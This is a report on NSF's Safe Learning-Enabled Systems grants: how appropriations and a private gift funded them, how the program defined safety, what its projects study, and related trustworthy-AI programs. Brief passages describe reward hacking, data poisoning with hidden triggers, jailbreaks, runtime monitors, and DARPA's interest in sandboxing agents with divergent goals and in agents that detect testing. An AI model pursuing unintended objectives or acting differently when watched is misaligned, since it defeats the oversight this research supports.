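# NSF research on safe and trustworthy AI and its funding through the Senate Commerce, Justice, Science appropriations bill

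## How a Senate spending bill and a private donation paid for NSF safety grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress founded in 1950, is the US federal agency that pays for basic research outside medicine, much of it at universities. Among other things, it pays computer scientists to study how AI systems fail and how to make them safe enough for a car, a hospital or a power grid. Nearly all of NSF's money comes from the Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies appropriations act, or CJS bill, one of the spending laws that Congress passes each year.

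In February 2023 NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), its only program devoted to AI safety by name. SLES paid for research on how to design learning-enabled systems, which contain machine-learning components, and show that they are safe. Most of the money came from NSF's appropriation. The rest came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which joined the program together with the foundation Good Ventures.

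### From the President's request to an NSF account

The federal fiscal year starts on October 1 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2023 began in October 2022. Months before the fiscal year starts, the President sends Congress a budget request, and each agency adds a detailed case for its own share. NSF's latest, the *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), is dated April 3, 2026. Congress can ignore these requests. For fiscal 2026, the White House proposed cutting NSF by 57 percent, but neither House nor Senate appropriators agreed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026).

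The House and Senate Appropriations Committees each have a subcommittee for the CJS bill. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, chairs the Senate subcommittee; Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, chaired it when NSF opened SLES. The subcommittee drafts a bill, and the full committee votes on it and publishes it with a long report that explains the amounts and adds instructions to the agencies. The two chambers must then agree on a single text, pass it and send it to the President.

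Congress seldom finishes its spending bills by October, when the fiscal year begins. Moran submitted the Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2026 on July 17, 2025, and the House committee reported its own on September 12. Neither was in force when the year began, and a stopgap law later kept NSF at the previous year's level until the end of January. The final bill, which also covered energy, water and the environment, was introduced on January 6, 2026. The House passed it by 397 votes to 28 two days later, and the President signed it on January 23, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *H.R. 6938* (2026). The Senate vote was 82 to 15, according to LegiScan's *US HB6938* (2026).

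Congress generally sets a sum for each of NSF's six accounts without dividing it further. The largest account, Research and Related Activities, pays for most research grants. The Senate Appropriations Committee's report *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) proposed one figure for that account and listed eleven parts of it. One of these is the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE), which runs most of NSF's AI research programs. Neither the committee nor the House gave CISE its own figure. NSF's own spending plan set CISE's funding at $989.4 million for fiscal 2024, the second of the two years for which the agency planned SLES.

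Congress sometimes specifies funding for individual NSF projects. In the same report, the Senate committee rejected a proposal to close one of the two LIGO gravitational-wave detectors and set a minimum of $49 million for running both. SLES is small enough to be funded without its own line.

### How far report language binds NSF

The LIGO floor is an example of report language, meaning instructions in a committee report, or in the explanatory statement that accompanies a final bill, rather than in the law itself. Anyone who wanted Congress to protect AI safety research at NSF would probably start by asking for a sentence in report language. Aherne explained in *Appropriations Report Language* (2023) that such language does not bind an agency as a statute does, but it shapes how agencies read the statute.

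The leading case arose from the Indian Health Service's decision to end a treatment program for disabled Native American children in the Southwest. The Service ran the program from 1978 to 1985 and paid for it out of its yearly lump-sum appropriation. Congress never appropriated money for the program by name, but it heard about the program year after year, and a House committee praised it in a report. When the Service ended the treatment to build a nationwide program instead, children who had been eligible sued, and two lower courts ruled for them.

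The Supreme Court reversed unanimously in Lincoln v. Vigil (1993). The justices held that the agency decides how to divide a lump sum, and that mentions in legislative history do not create legal duties. They also held that the Service did not have to invite public comment before ending the program. The same reasoning applies to a CISE program that NSF funds from a lump sum, as long as NSF respects statutory limits.

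Matthew Lawrence criticizes the ruling in the Washington University Law Review, arguing that the "tradition" of judicial restraint on which the justices relied did not exist before the case, and that the government's lawyer first raised it in rebuttal at oral argument. His argument may give a later Court good reason to reconsider the ruling, but a researcher whose program has closed cannot use it in court today.

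Congress can make report language binding by referring to it in the act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined seven provisions of the 2008 spending act that did this and found them binding. One fixed certain development grants at 98 percent of the amounts in the explanatory statement. Appropriators sometimes write as though this step were unnecessary. In its 2025 report, the Senate Appropriations Committee told NASA that the funding priorities in the bill and the explanatory statement were "equivalent to any statutory requirement." Under Lincoln, a committee report cannot give the explanatory statement the force of law.

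Agencies mostly comply anyway, because the same committees write next year's bill. In 2025, for example, the Senate committee complained that NSF, NASA and the Commerce Department had failed to deliver substantive spending plans, and in response it reduced their freedom to move money between accounts.

The statute itself contains one rule on starting and stopping programs. Under Section 505 of the fiscal 2026 act (Congressional Record, 2026), an agency that shifts money to create or eliminate a program must notify both Appropriations Committees 30 days ahead. It must do the same before it adds more than $500,000 or 5 percent, whichever is less, to an existing program. The committees can object during those 30 days, but they don't vote on the change. The Senate committee defines such a shift as a departure from the purposes in the bill and its explanatory statement or, if those don't cover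 the matter, in the President's request. Under that definition, NSF would not have to notify the committees about a new program it had already described in its request.

SLES could therefore begin and end without a vote in Congress. NSF planned it for two fiscal years and now lists it as archived.

### From CISE to a grant

Program directors in CISE fund research from their share of the account by publishing a solicitation, a call for proposals on a set subject with its own rules, deadlines and budget. NSF published the solicitation for these grants, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, on February 27, 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Non-profit research organizations and US colleges and universities could apply, but companies could not. Each researcher could take part in only one proposal per deadline and hold at most two awards over the life of the program.

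An NSF program officer reads each proposal and usually sends it to between three and ten outside experts. They judge whether the work would advance knowledge and whether it would benefit society, the two tests NSF applies to everything it funds. For SLES, they also judged how each team defined safety and planned to check its results. The program officer weighs the experts' advice and makes a recommendation to a division director, who approves or declines the proposal, if possible within six months of the deadline.

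After a proposal is approved, a separate division reviews its business and financial side, and only that division's grants officers can commit NSF's money. The award then goes to the university, which holds it on the researcher's behalf. NSF planned SLES awards as standard grants, for which it commits the full amount at the outset, so SLES projects can still be running after the program has closed.

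### The $20 million plan and the $5 million gift

NSF planned to spend $20 million on SLES, $10 million in each of fiscal 2023 and 2024, and expected to make about nine awards a year. These would include up to five smaller projects of at most $800,000 over three years and up to four larger ones of at most $1.5 million over four years. Nine awards at those maximums would total $10 million. NSF announced a slightly higher total of $10.9 million for the first round.

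For NSF, $10 million is very little money. It is about 0.13 percent of the roughly $7.83 billion, including a supplement, that Congress gave the Research and Related Activities account for fiscal 2023, and about 1 percent of the CISE budget for 2024. It was much larger relative to spending on AI safety. A commenter on *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post announcing the call on the forum LessWrong, cited an estimate that the world had spent between $10 million and $50 million on AI safety in 2020.

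Open Philanthropy recommended a private grant of $5 million to NSF, which would pass the money on to research projects. It filed the grant under its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Congressional appropriators did not have to approve this donation. NSF can accept donations, and the Congressional Research Service counts them separately from the money Congress appropriates.

The $5 million gift would cover a quarter of the $20 million plan, leaving taxpayers to pay about $15 million. NSF's call did not break the total down by source, so this split assumes the gift was part of the $20 million and not an addition to it. The LessWrong post supports that assumption, because its author thanked Open Philanthropy for funding a portion of the program.

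It is less clear whether Good Ventures gave additional money. NSF put the foundation's logo on the call, named it as a partner throughout, and suggested that grantees thank both Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy for "funds provided to the National Science Foundation." Read literally, that means both paid, but no figure for a separate Good Ventures gift has been found. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has long supplied most of the money for the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, which could explain why NSF named both. At least one award abstract, in a copy on the grant-search site GrantEngine, credits Open Philanthropy alone. The two names probably refer to a single gift of $5 million. A second gift is possible, and would mean the private share was more than a quarter.

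### What the donors could and could not decide

A private donor to a public research program might use its money to steer public science, most obviously by influencing who wins grants. NSF set rules in its call for proposals to address this risk. NSF ran the peer review and made the award decisions. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review and see the proposals, the reviews without the reviewers' names, and the summaries of panel discussions. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. After the awards, NSF shares each project's annual and final reports with both organizations.

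On paper this is a firm separation, because a funder that cannot vote on a proposal or learn which reviewer wrote what has little means of rewarding a favorite. But the funders still had an advantage: they could see the rejected proposals as well as the winning ones, so they could study what all the applicants wanted to do and might choose to fund ideas that NSF turned down. The ban also covers only employees, so a professor who already held an Open Philanthropy grant could apply like anyone else.

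The larger gap comes before any proposals arrived, when someone had to decide that NSF would hold a competition on AI safety and what would count as a good entry. According to the LessWrong post, the call for proposals followed "a year of negotiation," and Open Philanthropy's support was "essential to creating this opportunity." The post's author was clearly pleased with the result and had reason to be generous with thanks, so "essential" may be too strong. Still, NSF itself described the program as building on the "joint goals" of the three partners, which makes it unlikely that the donor only provided money.

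Some of the call's wording also echoes Open Philanthropy's concerns about AI. One failure that NSF wanted researchers to prevent was "competently achieving unintended objectives," a central worry of people who study risks from advanced AI. NSF also excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks. The LessWrong post took this to rule out work that makes AI much more capable. A commenter correctly objected that the exclusion is narrower and leaves room for safety tools that also help build stronger systems. None of this proves that Open Philanthropy wrote any of the call. Most of it concerns robustness, uncertainty and verification, which computer scientists had already been studying for a long time, and program officers who shared the donor's concerns could have written the same text unaided.

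Appropriators seem comfortable with such arrangements. In its 2025 report, the Senate Appropriations Committee wrote that foundations bring expertise and resources to NSF-funded research, and it strongly encouraged the agency to seek partnerships. NSF also kept the power to refuse, and it provided most of the money. But if the post is right about how the program began, a $5 million gift drew about $15 million of public money to a subject that NSF had not funded under that name before. In that case, the gift had a modest influence on the research agenda, and the partnership rules cover only what happened after the agenda was set.

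## What Safe Learning-Enabled Systems counted as safety, and what its projects did

In its call for SLES proposals, NSF asked each team to define safety for its own system. The team had to state in plain English an end-to-end safety property, meaning a property of the whole system in use rather than the accuracy of one component. The property could be mathematical, with error bounds, or empirical. The team also had to explain why the property was critical and list the assumptions about the environment under which it would hold. It then had to supply a technique for establishing how far the system had the property, and validate that technique with rigorous experiments.

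A hospital delivery robot would need a more specific safety claim than "avoids people." A start would be "stays at least 20 inches from any person on 99.99 percent of trips, on dry floors, in normal lighting, at walking speed." Engineers could test that claim, and the hospital would know when it stopped applying.

NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked separate sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and the validation. It did the same with larger projects that did not plan experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

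### Why NSF judged a fixed test set too weak

Computer scientists usually evaluate a machine-learning model by running it on a fixed set of examples and counting the errors. NSF considered this test too weak for high-stakes uses because the error count is a poor guide to how the model performs in conditions the examples do not cover.

Counting test errors is weak evidence of safety even if conditions never change. If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 randomly drawn examples, we can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 0.03 percent. A controller that makes ten decisions a second could still fail about once every six minutes.

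At the other extreme, engineers could try to prove that no possible input leads to a failure, which NSF thought "difficult, if not impossible." It steered researchers toward a middle course of generating test data systematically from operating environments that are realistic but "appropriately pessimistic." It also wanted continued monitoring after deployment, since nobody can list every hazard in advance. Michael Littman, a division director at NSF, told Federal News Network that the aim was software that "remains safe even as it continues to adapt" to its data.

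### Three cases at the boundary

NSF would exclude a proposal that offered only a more accurate tumor classifier. Missing fewer tumors would make patients safer, but the rules did not allow safety to be merely a by-product of better performance. The team could qualify by promising that the classifier would miss at most 2 percent of tumors on scanners from hospitals outside its training data, or that it would refer unfamiliar scans to a radiologist, and showing how it would establish this.

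NSF excluded "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries," which it funds elsewhere, from the program. This rules out defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, but work on a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to an honest user would still be in scope. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because researchers studying how a system fails often search for the worst input, as an attacker would. NSF funded a Virginia project with "adversarial scenarios" in its title, so the exclusion evidently did not cover adversaries used only for testing.

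The third case is a model that is "competently achieving unintended objectives." A cleaning robot that earns points for leaving no visible dirt might learn to push the dirt under a rug. The robot makes no errors by the measure it was trained on, so accuracy tests would not reveal the problem. Work on this is clearly in scope, but the demand for a precise safety property is hard to meet here because people cannot easily write down what they want. A project at the University of Utah starts from that difficulty. *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025) presents it as the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

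### The eleven projects of 2023

In October 2023 NSF announced 11 projects, two more than it had planned for the first round. Many combine several methods, but they fall roughly into five groups.

**Detecting unfamiliar inputs.** A model that has learned to tell cats from dogs may label a fox as a dog with high confidence. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison are designing algorithms that recognize when an input falls outside the normal data. Researchers at Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, are studying the same problem in power systems, where the most important events are rare and engineers have little data on them.

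A project at the University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley studies how a machine should respond after it encounters something unfamiliar. According to Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, engineers first train the system on every hazard they can predict, such as randomized surroundings and the worst conditions they expect. In use, the system detects hazards they did not predict, adapts to them and records data for the next round of design. The team plans to test this with a four-legged robot on a search-and-rescue course. The robot would learn more about slipping from a step onto a patch of oil than from hours on flat ground, and the team wants a theory that measures how much more.

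Nikolai Matni, who leads the project, uses "end-to-end" for this whole cycle of design and deployment, while others use it for the whole machine. Matni is "okay with losing a few robots" during that cycle. That is reasonable for search-and-rescue robots, but a hospital could not learn about unforeseen hazards by letting patients be harmed.

Some teams leave the learned component unchanged and add a runtime supervisor. Princeton is building one that continuously monitors robots such as self-driving cars and intervenes when necessary. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of South Carolina are extending an older engineering design called Simplex. In Simplex, a capable but unproven controller runs the machine until a monitor switches control to a simpler, trusted one. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, lists transportation, space exploration, health care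 and power as possible uses. This approach appeals because engineers don't have to understand the learned controller. They still have to trust the monitor and the backup, and the monitor must act while the backup can still prevent an accident.

**Reinforcement learning with guarantees.** In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It usually maximizes the average reward, which can hide rare disasters. The University of Michigan, Arizona State University and Ohio State University are working with distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the full range of outcomes so that a designer can limit the worst ones. Arizona State's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* lists $750,000 for its share and an end date of September 2027. A second Pennsylvania project combines reinforcement learning with conformal prediction,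 a statistical method explained below.

**Stress testing and verification.** The Virginia project looks for rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improves the software to prevent those failures. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln and Augusta University are developing ways to assess whole autonomous systems. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* defines safety for the system as a whole. The behavior that arises when several learning components interact with the physical world must meet the safety requirements. The team wants both yes-or-no and numerical answers. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) explains that testing offers no formal guarantee, while formal verification offers one but is hard to apply to large systems.

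**Generative AI.** Harvard proposed mathematically rigorous checks and fail-safes to keep systems like ChatGPT behaving as intended. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Illinois are developing algorithms to verify and enforce safety constraints on models that produce output one piece at a time, as language models do.

### Conformal prediction and distribution shift

The second Pennsylvania project, SpecsRL, aims to train a robot to cook pasta and set a table. According to the GRASP Lab, the university's robotics laboratory, the team plans to create a language for specifying tasks with logic and visual examples, such as examples of water boiling or being spilled. The team will also develop methods to estimate the robot's uncertainty, monitors that let the robot check its work, and stress tests. It will test the system in simulation and in a mock kitchen.

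Conformal prediction is a way to handle the uncertainty. Classifiers usually attach a confidence to each answer, but that figure is often unreliable: a model may be right far less than 60 percent of the time when it reports 60 percent confidence. Bojchevski (2026), in *Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, notes that most models have this flaw. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, C(X), for an input X. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and the true answer Y then falls in the set with a guaranteed probability:

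P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose engineers choose α = 0.1 and keep 99 labeled photos of road signs out of training. They score each photo as one minus the probability the model gave to the correct sign, so a high score means the model did badly. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90 as their threshold. Say it is 0.75.

For a new photo, the set includes every sign with a score of at most 0.75, meaning the model gives it at least a 25 percent chance. In Bojchevski's example, the model gives "stop" 60 percent, "yield" 30 percent, "turn" 6 percent and "go" 4 percent. The set is therefore "stop" and "yield," and a car that allows for both will slow down.

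The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new photo comes from the same source as the other 99, and no scores are tied, the score of its true sign is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. The set includes the true sign exactly when that score is in the first 90 places, which has a probability of 90 percent. The guarantee holds even with a poor model, but the sets are larger and less useful.

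It does require that the new photo come from the same source. This condition fails under distribution shift, when the data the model meets in use differ from the data engineers used for training or calibration. If the engineers took their 99 photos in daylight and the car now drives through fog, the model might give the correct sign less than a 25 percent chance in four cases out of ten. The threshold would still be 0.75, so the sets would miss the true sign 40 percent of the time instead of the promised 10 percent. The basic procedure would give no warning. Rajeev Alur, the lead investigator of SpecsRL, and his colleagues call probabilistic and statistical methods "brittle in handling distribution shifts."

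Even without a shift, 90 percent is only an average. If nine photos in ten show daylight scenes and the rest show night scenes, the sets could be right for 95 percent of the daylight scenes but only 45 percent of the night scenes and still meet the guarantee. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because a robot that changes how it acts also changes what its camera records. The monitors and stress tests in SpecsRL are therefore essential to its safety case.

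### The second round

NSF made further awards in 2024, but no official count or total has been found. Universities and researchers have described at least five of the projects.

| Institution | Subject | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Hampshire | Robots that learn from human demonstrations to help older people live at home | $1,499,417 |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Safe graph neural networks (NetSafe) | $800,000 |
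| University of Utah | Learning what people want, with high-confidence guarantees | $439,425 |
| Georgia Tech | Combining two kinds of reinforcement learning | $400,000 |
| Purdue University | Testing and repairing self-driving software in near-collisions | Not found |

The amounts come from the University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*; Adams (2024), *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*; the curriculum vitae of Brown, who leads the Utah project; and Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. They total about $3.1 million, less than a third of the $10 million NSF had planned for the year. Georgia Tech shares its project with at least one other institution, so its $400,000 probably covers only part of the work. CPS-VO, a website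 for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems, lists the Georgia Tech and Purdue awards as running until September 2027.

The full round was probably about twice as large as this list. The ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists 21 SLES investigators scheduled to give short talks at their program meeting in February 2025. Eleven of the talks match first-round projects by title or speaker, nine do not, and one could belong to either round. That suggests nine or ten second-round projects, close to the nine NSF had planned. The subjects missing from the table include teams of interacting robots or software agents, editing large models, and aligning machine behavior with human norms.

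The new projects also broadened the idea of safety. A graph neural network learns from linked data, such as bank accounts and the transfers between them. *NetSafe* (Tong and He, 2025) defines safety for such networks as assured performance despite outside perturbations and shifts in the data. An Ohio State project, *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem* (Zhang, 2025), studies shifts that the system itself causes, and cites people who manipulated their data to qualify for a welfare program. A model that was accurate when officials adopted it can become less accurate because people respond to it, and no test on old data would predict that change.

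### What the projects have produced so far

No paper that credits an SLES award by name has been found. SLES-funded papers very likely exist, but a search by program name could miss them because authors often meet NSF's requirement to acknowledge funding by giving only a grant number. Without these papers, it is hard to judge how well any of the methods works. The talks from the 2025 meeting do show what the teams were working on, including two lines of research on generative and other large models.

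One concerns changing a large model without training it again from scratch. Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching*, starts from a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Call the original parameters θ_pre and the parameters after further training on task i θ_i. The difference between them, τ_i = θ_i − θ_pre, is a "task vector," a record of what the further training changed. Engineers can merge several tasks into one model by adding a weighted average of these vectors to the original:

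θ_merged = θ_pre + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + … + α_kτ_k

The α's here are nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and they are unrelated to the error rate in conformal prediction. Suppose training for one task raises a parameter from 1.0 to 1.4, and separate training for another task lowers it from 1.0 to 0.8. The changes are +0.4 and −0.2, so equal weights give a merged value of 1.1. The merged change of +0.1 is only a quarter of the first task's change and goes in the opposite direction from the second's. Zhao's project tries to locate the few parameters that matter for each task, which should reduce such conflicts. If a harmful behavior also depended on a few parameters, engineers might be able to remove it without changing the rest of the model. They would still have to show that the behavior was gone and not just absent from their tests.

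The other talk, by Hanlin Zhang of Harvard, was about the impossibility of strong watermarking. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a detector recognize AI-generated text or images, and a strong one could not be removed without reducing their quality. An impossibility result can be as useful as a new method, because it shows governments and companies that they shouldn't rely on a safeguard that a determined person can defeat. The subject is also close to the research on adversaries that NSF had excluded.

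### Robots and vehicles, or advanced AI

Seven of the 11 projects in the first round of SLES focus on robots, vehicles, power grids or other autonomous machines, and two focus on generative AI. Readers who worry mainly about advanced general-purpose AI may object to this balance. Alur and colleagues report that most SLES investigators came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems, the study of machines in which software controls physical parts.

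The call itself was broader. NSF included "foundational learning-based systems that may be subsequently applied in many downstream domains," a description that fits large language models. It also said that safety might require "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models," to find behavior that testing from the outside would miss. This is close to what many researchers on advanced AI want, because a model with unintended objectives could behave well in every test. Yet NSF did not mention such work in any of its 11 first-round project summaries. The editing project from the 2025 meeting comes closest to it.

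The requirements probably contributed to this imbalance. A team can state precisely that a car must stay in its lane and measure whether it does. Defining harmful advice mathematically is much harder, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that safety is less well defined for chatbots than for robots. They also report that researchers struggle to prove strong limits on how large language models behave. By asking for precise properties and rigorous evidence, NSF made grantees easier to hold to account, but it also gave an advantage to fields where researchers already knew how to supply both.

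Some of the robotics work could still apply to software agents. Engineers do not need to know how an unreliable component works to build a supervisor that takes control from it, so they could build one for a software agent as well as a car. They would first have to specify which actions the agent must never take and find a fallback as dependable as stopping a car.

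## How NSF's trustworthy AI grants differ from its safety grants

In May 2023, the month of the first SLES deadline, NSF opened a research institute for trustworthy AI with a $20 million award, as much as it planned to spend on all of SLES. Trustworthy AI is a broader idea than safe AI. The usual American definition comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, "with harmful bias managed." NIST is now revising the framework.

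NIST calls a system safe if, "under defined conditions," it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Those conditions resemble the assumptions that every SLES team had to list. But an SLES team had to show that its system met a stated safety property, while a researcher in trustworthy AI can work on any of the seven characteristics without studying danger. NIST warns that the characteristics can conflict. For example, protecting privacy can make a model less accurate when data are scarce.

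A model can be explainable and, by one common measure, fair, but still be dangerous. Suppose a hospital decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first using a model that adds up points for five symptoms. Any nurse can check how it scored a patient, and it misses the same share of heart attacks, 8 percent, in every group of patients.

A second version misses 1 percent of emergencies, the limit the hospital set as its safety property. It misses 0.5 percent among patients who speak English, who make up nine in ten emergency patients, and 5.5 percent among the rest. The model meets its safety property even though it is eleven times as likely to miss an emergency in a patient who doesn't speak English. An SLES team could fix this by setting a limit for each group, but NSF left that choice to the team.

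### Where the trustworthy AI money went

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) opened in May 2023. NSF and NIST fund it, and the University of Maryland and George Washington University lead it, with Morgan State and Cornell as partners. The University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes its aims as broader participation in AI design, new technology and better-informed governance. The award abstract, copied in HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, gives two reasons for the work: AI can harm communities that have no part in developing it, and people will be slower to adopt systems they do not trust.

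TRAILS is still active. TRAILS (2025) announced seven small research grants on July 22, 2025, and George Washington University's *TRAILS Awards Over $515K for Trustworthy AI Research* (2026) reported five more on August 5, 2026. One of the latest grants funds a study of why people react differently to the same AI failure, and another funds a study of how local governments put broad AI principles into practice. Only one of the five projects looks much like SLES. Its engineers want to help drones make safer predictions when flying over cities, and will test the drones in simulations with changing light and unexpected obstacles.

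In 2019 NSF and Amazon each pledged $10 million over three years to Fairness in AI, a joint program for research on detecting and reducing bias and on making AI decisions easier to explain. Amazon, like Open Philanthropy later, had no vote on the awards. NSF issued the program's last call for proposals in 2021.

Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace is NSF's long-running program for computer security and privacy. Researchers could seek funding there for work that SLES excluded, such as defenses against jailbreaks. Its current status is less clear. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, NSF still includes the program in a list of acronyms for agency-wide investments but doesn't give it a chapter. In the AI chapter, NSF does promise research on "the interplay of AI and cybersecurity."

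The largest of these efforts is the National AI Research Institutes program, which NSF started in fiscal 2019 and which includes TRAILS. In *FY25 National AI Institutes*, NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, counts 25 institutes funded by NSF, the Department of Agriculture and their partners. In July 2025 Brian Stone, the NSF chief of staff who was then standing in as director, promised more. In *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*, he presented the new institutes as part of NSF's response to the White House's AI Action Plan.

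NSF then put $100 million into five new and continuing institutes and a hub that coordinates the network. The institutes' subjects range from materials discovery to science education. The new institute closest to trustworthy AI, led by Brown University, works on AI assistants that people can rely on, starting with mental health. For fiscal 2027, NSF plans to spend new institute money on AI for science and on the overlap of AI and quantum technology. If TRAILS runs for the usual five years, it will need new money in 2028, when its subject may no longer be a priority.

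### The grants NSF canceled in 2025

NSF began canceling grants in April 2025 as part of the Trump administration's campaign against diversity, equity and inclusion programs. *Federal science cuts roil university labs*, in the Indianapolis Business Journal, gave an early count of more than 380 canceled grants. One of the canceled projects studied how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. Others aimed to help people detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. These subjects fit NIST's list much better than they fit the SLES rules. It is unclear how the losses were distributed across NSF's programs.

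Some researchers got their grants back through the courts. In June 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered NSF to restore grants to University of California researchers in Thakur v. Trump. That August, in New York v. National Science Foundation, a judge in Manhattan refused to order similar relief for 16 states while their lawsuit continued. Both rulings were preliminary, but for a while a researcher's chance of keeping a grant depended partly on where they worked.

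### Extending safety to clinics and chatbots

Two months before the cancellations began, SLES researchers met at the University of Pennsylvania with specialists in machine-learning theory and language models, who were invited to widen the discussion. The workshop report by Alur and colleagues divides safety into three kinds. The first concerns what the system does, such as whether a drone hits the ceiling. The second is resistance to attackers, which SLES had excluded. The third concerns the people who use the system, and requires that it can explain its behavior and limits, so under this view a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons is unsafe.

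Researchers whom NSF had funded under a narrow definition of safety were therefore asking for a broader one, much closer to trustworthy AI. A broader definition covers more of the ways a chatbot can hurt someone, but makes it harder to tell when a project has succeeded.

The recommendations for medicine are more concrete. Regulators judge medical products largely by clinical trials, and the usual methods suit a modest number of well-organized measurements. If a hospital retrains its AI model as new patient data arrive, the trial results apply to an older version. Alur and colleagues call for statistical tools that would allow retraining without lowering the standard of evidence. They point out that any new patient may differ from everyone in the training data, so a model should estimate its uncertainty for each case. The triage model could then refer an unusual patient to a nurse instead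 of making an unreliable prediction. They also want explanations that clinicians can understand and protection against attacks that reveal whether a particular person's records were in the training data.

The first task in making chatbots safe is to write down what safety means. The workshop's participants wanted specification languages that can combine absolute rules with statistical ones. For example, a hospital chatbot might have to never reveal one patient's records to another, and to keep dangerous doses to fewer than one in 100,000 answers. The participants also wanted shared benchmarks, and designs that stay safe when users make mistakes or try to exploit the system.

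The problem grows when a chatbot becomes an agent that can operate other software. One proposal is to build formal verification into the agent's work, checking its behavior against a written specification. Another is to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data so that a secret signal later triggers harmful behavior. The participants had no solution for agents and asked whether it is "conceivably feasible" to guarantee that an agent's calls to other software are safe.

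They also worried about too much caution. SLES favored pessimistic tests, but exaggerating the worst case can make a system less safe. For example, a triage model that marks every patient as urgent will never miss a heart attack, but it won't help a doctor decide whom to treat first.

### From "trustworthy" to "interpretability, control and robustness"

In 2023 NSF described its AI work in terms close to NIST's. In its *Artificial Intelligence Factsheet* (2023), it promised support for "fairness, ethics, accountability, transparency, reliability, safety and security," and for protecting privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The White House used similar language. Its August 2023 instructions to agencies on research budgets listed "trustworthy" AI first, according to Axios' *AI tops White House FY2025 R&D priorities* (2023).

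The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan instead lists interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability means understanding why a model produced a given output. Control means methods for making a system do what people intend and stopping it when it doesn't. Robustness, in the plan's research program, means resistance to adversaries. Breaking Defense reported that the plan justifies the work on the grounds that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output," which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

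NSF's budget requests changed in the same direction. In the *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* chapter of its fiscal 2026 request, NSF proposed to support research on the "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making." In the next year's request, the matching phrase was "interpretability, control and robustness." The surrounding list of research topics stayed mostly the same.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the President's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that agencies were still applying the order unevenly in December. NSF's web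 page now titled *Super Intelligence* dates the agency's "super intelligence research" to the early 1960s, but its link for finding "funding in SI" searches for "artificial intelligence."

### AI Forge, the new program

The Action Plan also called on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, to lead work on the three subjects with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST. The agencies named the resulting program AI Forge. NSF's *AI Forge* describes the program's purpose as achieving breakthroughs in AI "for national security."

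DARPA's research guide *AI Forge* (2026) covers several problems that received little attention in the first round of SLES. Eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies helped choose the guide's research problems at a workshop in January 2026. DARPA wants researchers to build sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do, on the assumption that the agent's learned goals may differ from its operator's. It also wants tests that still work when an agent detects that it is being tested, and ways to find the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions.

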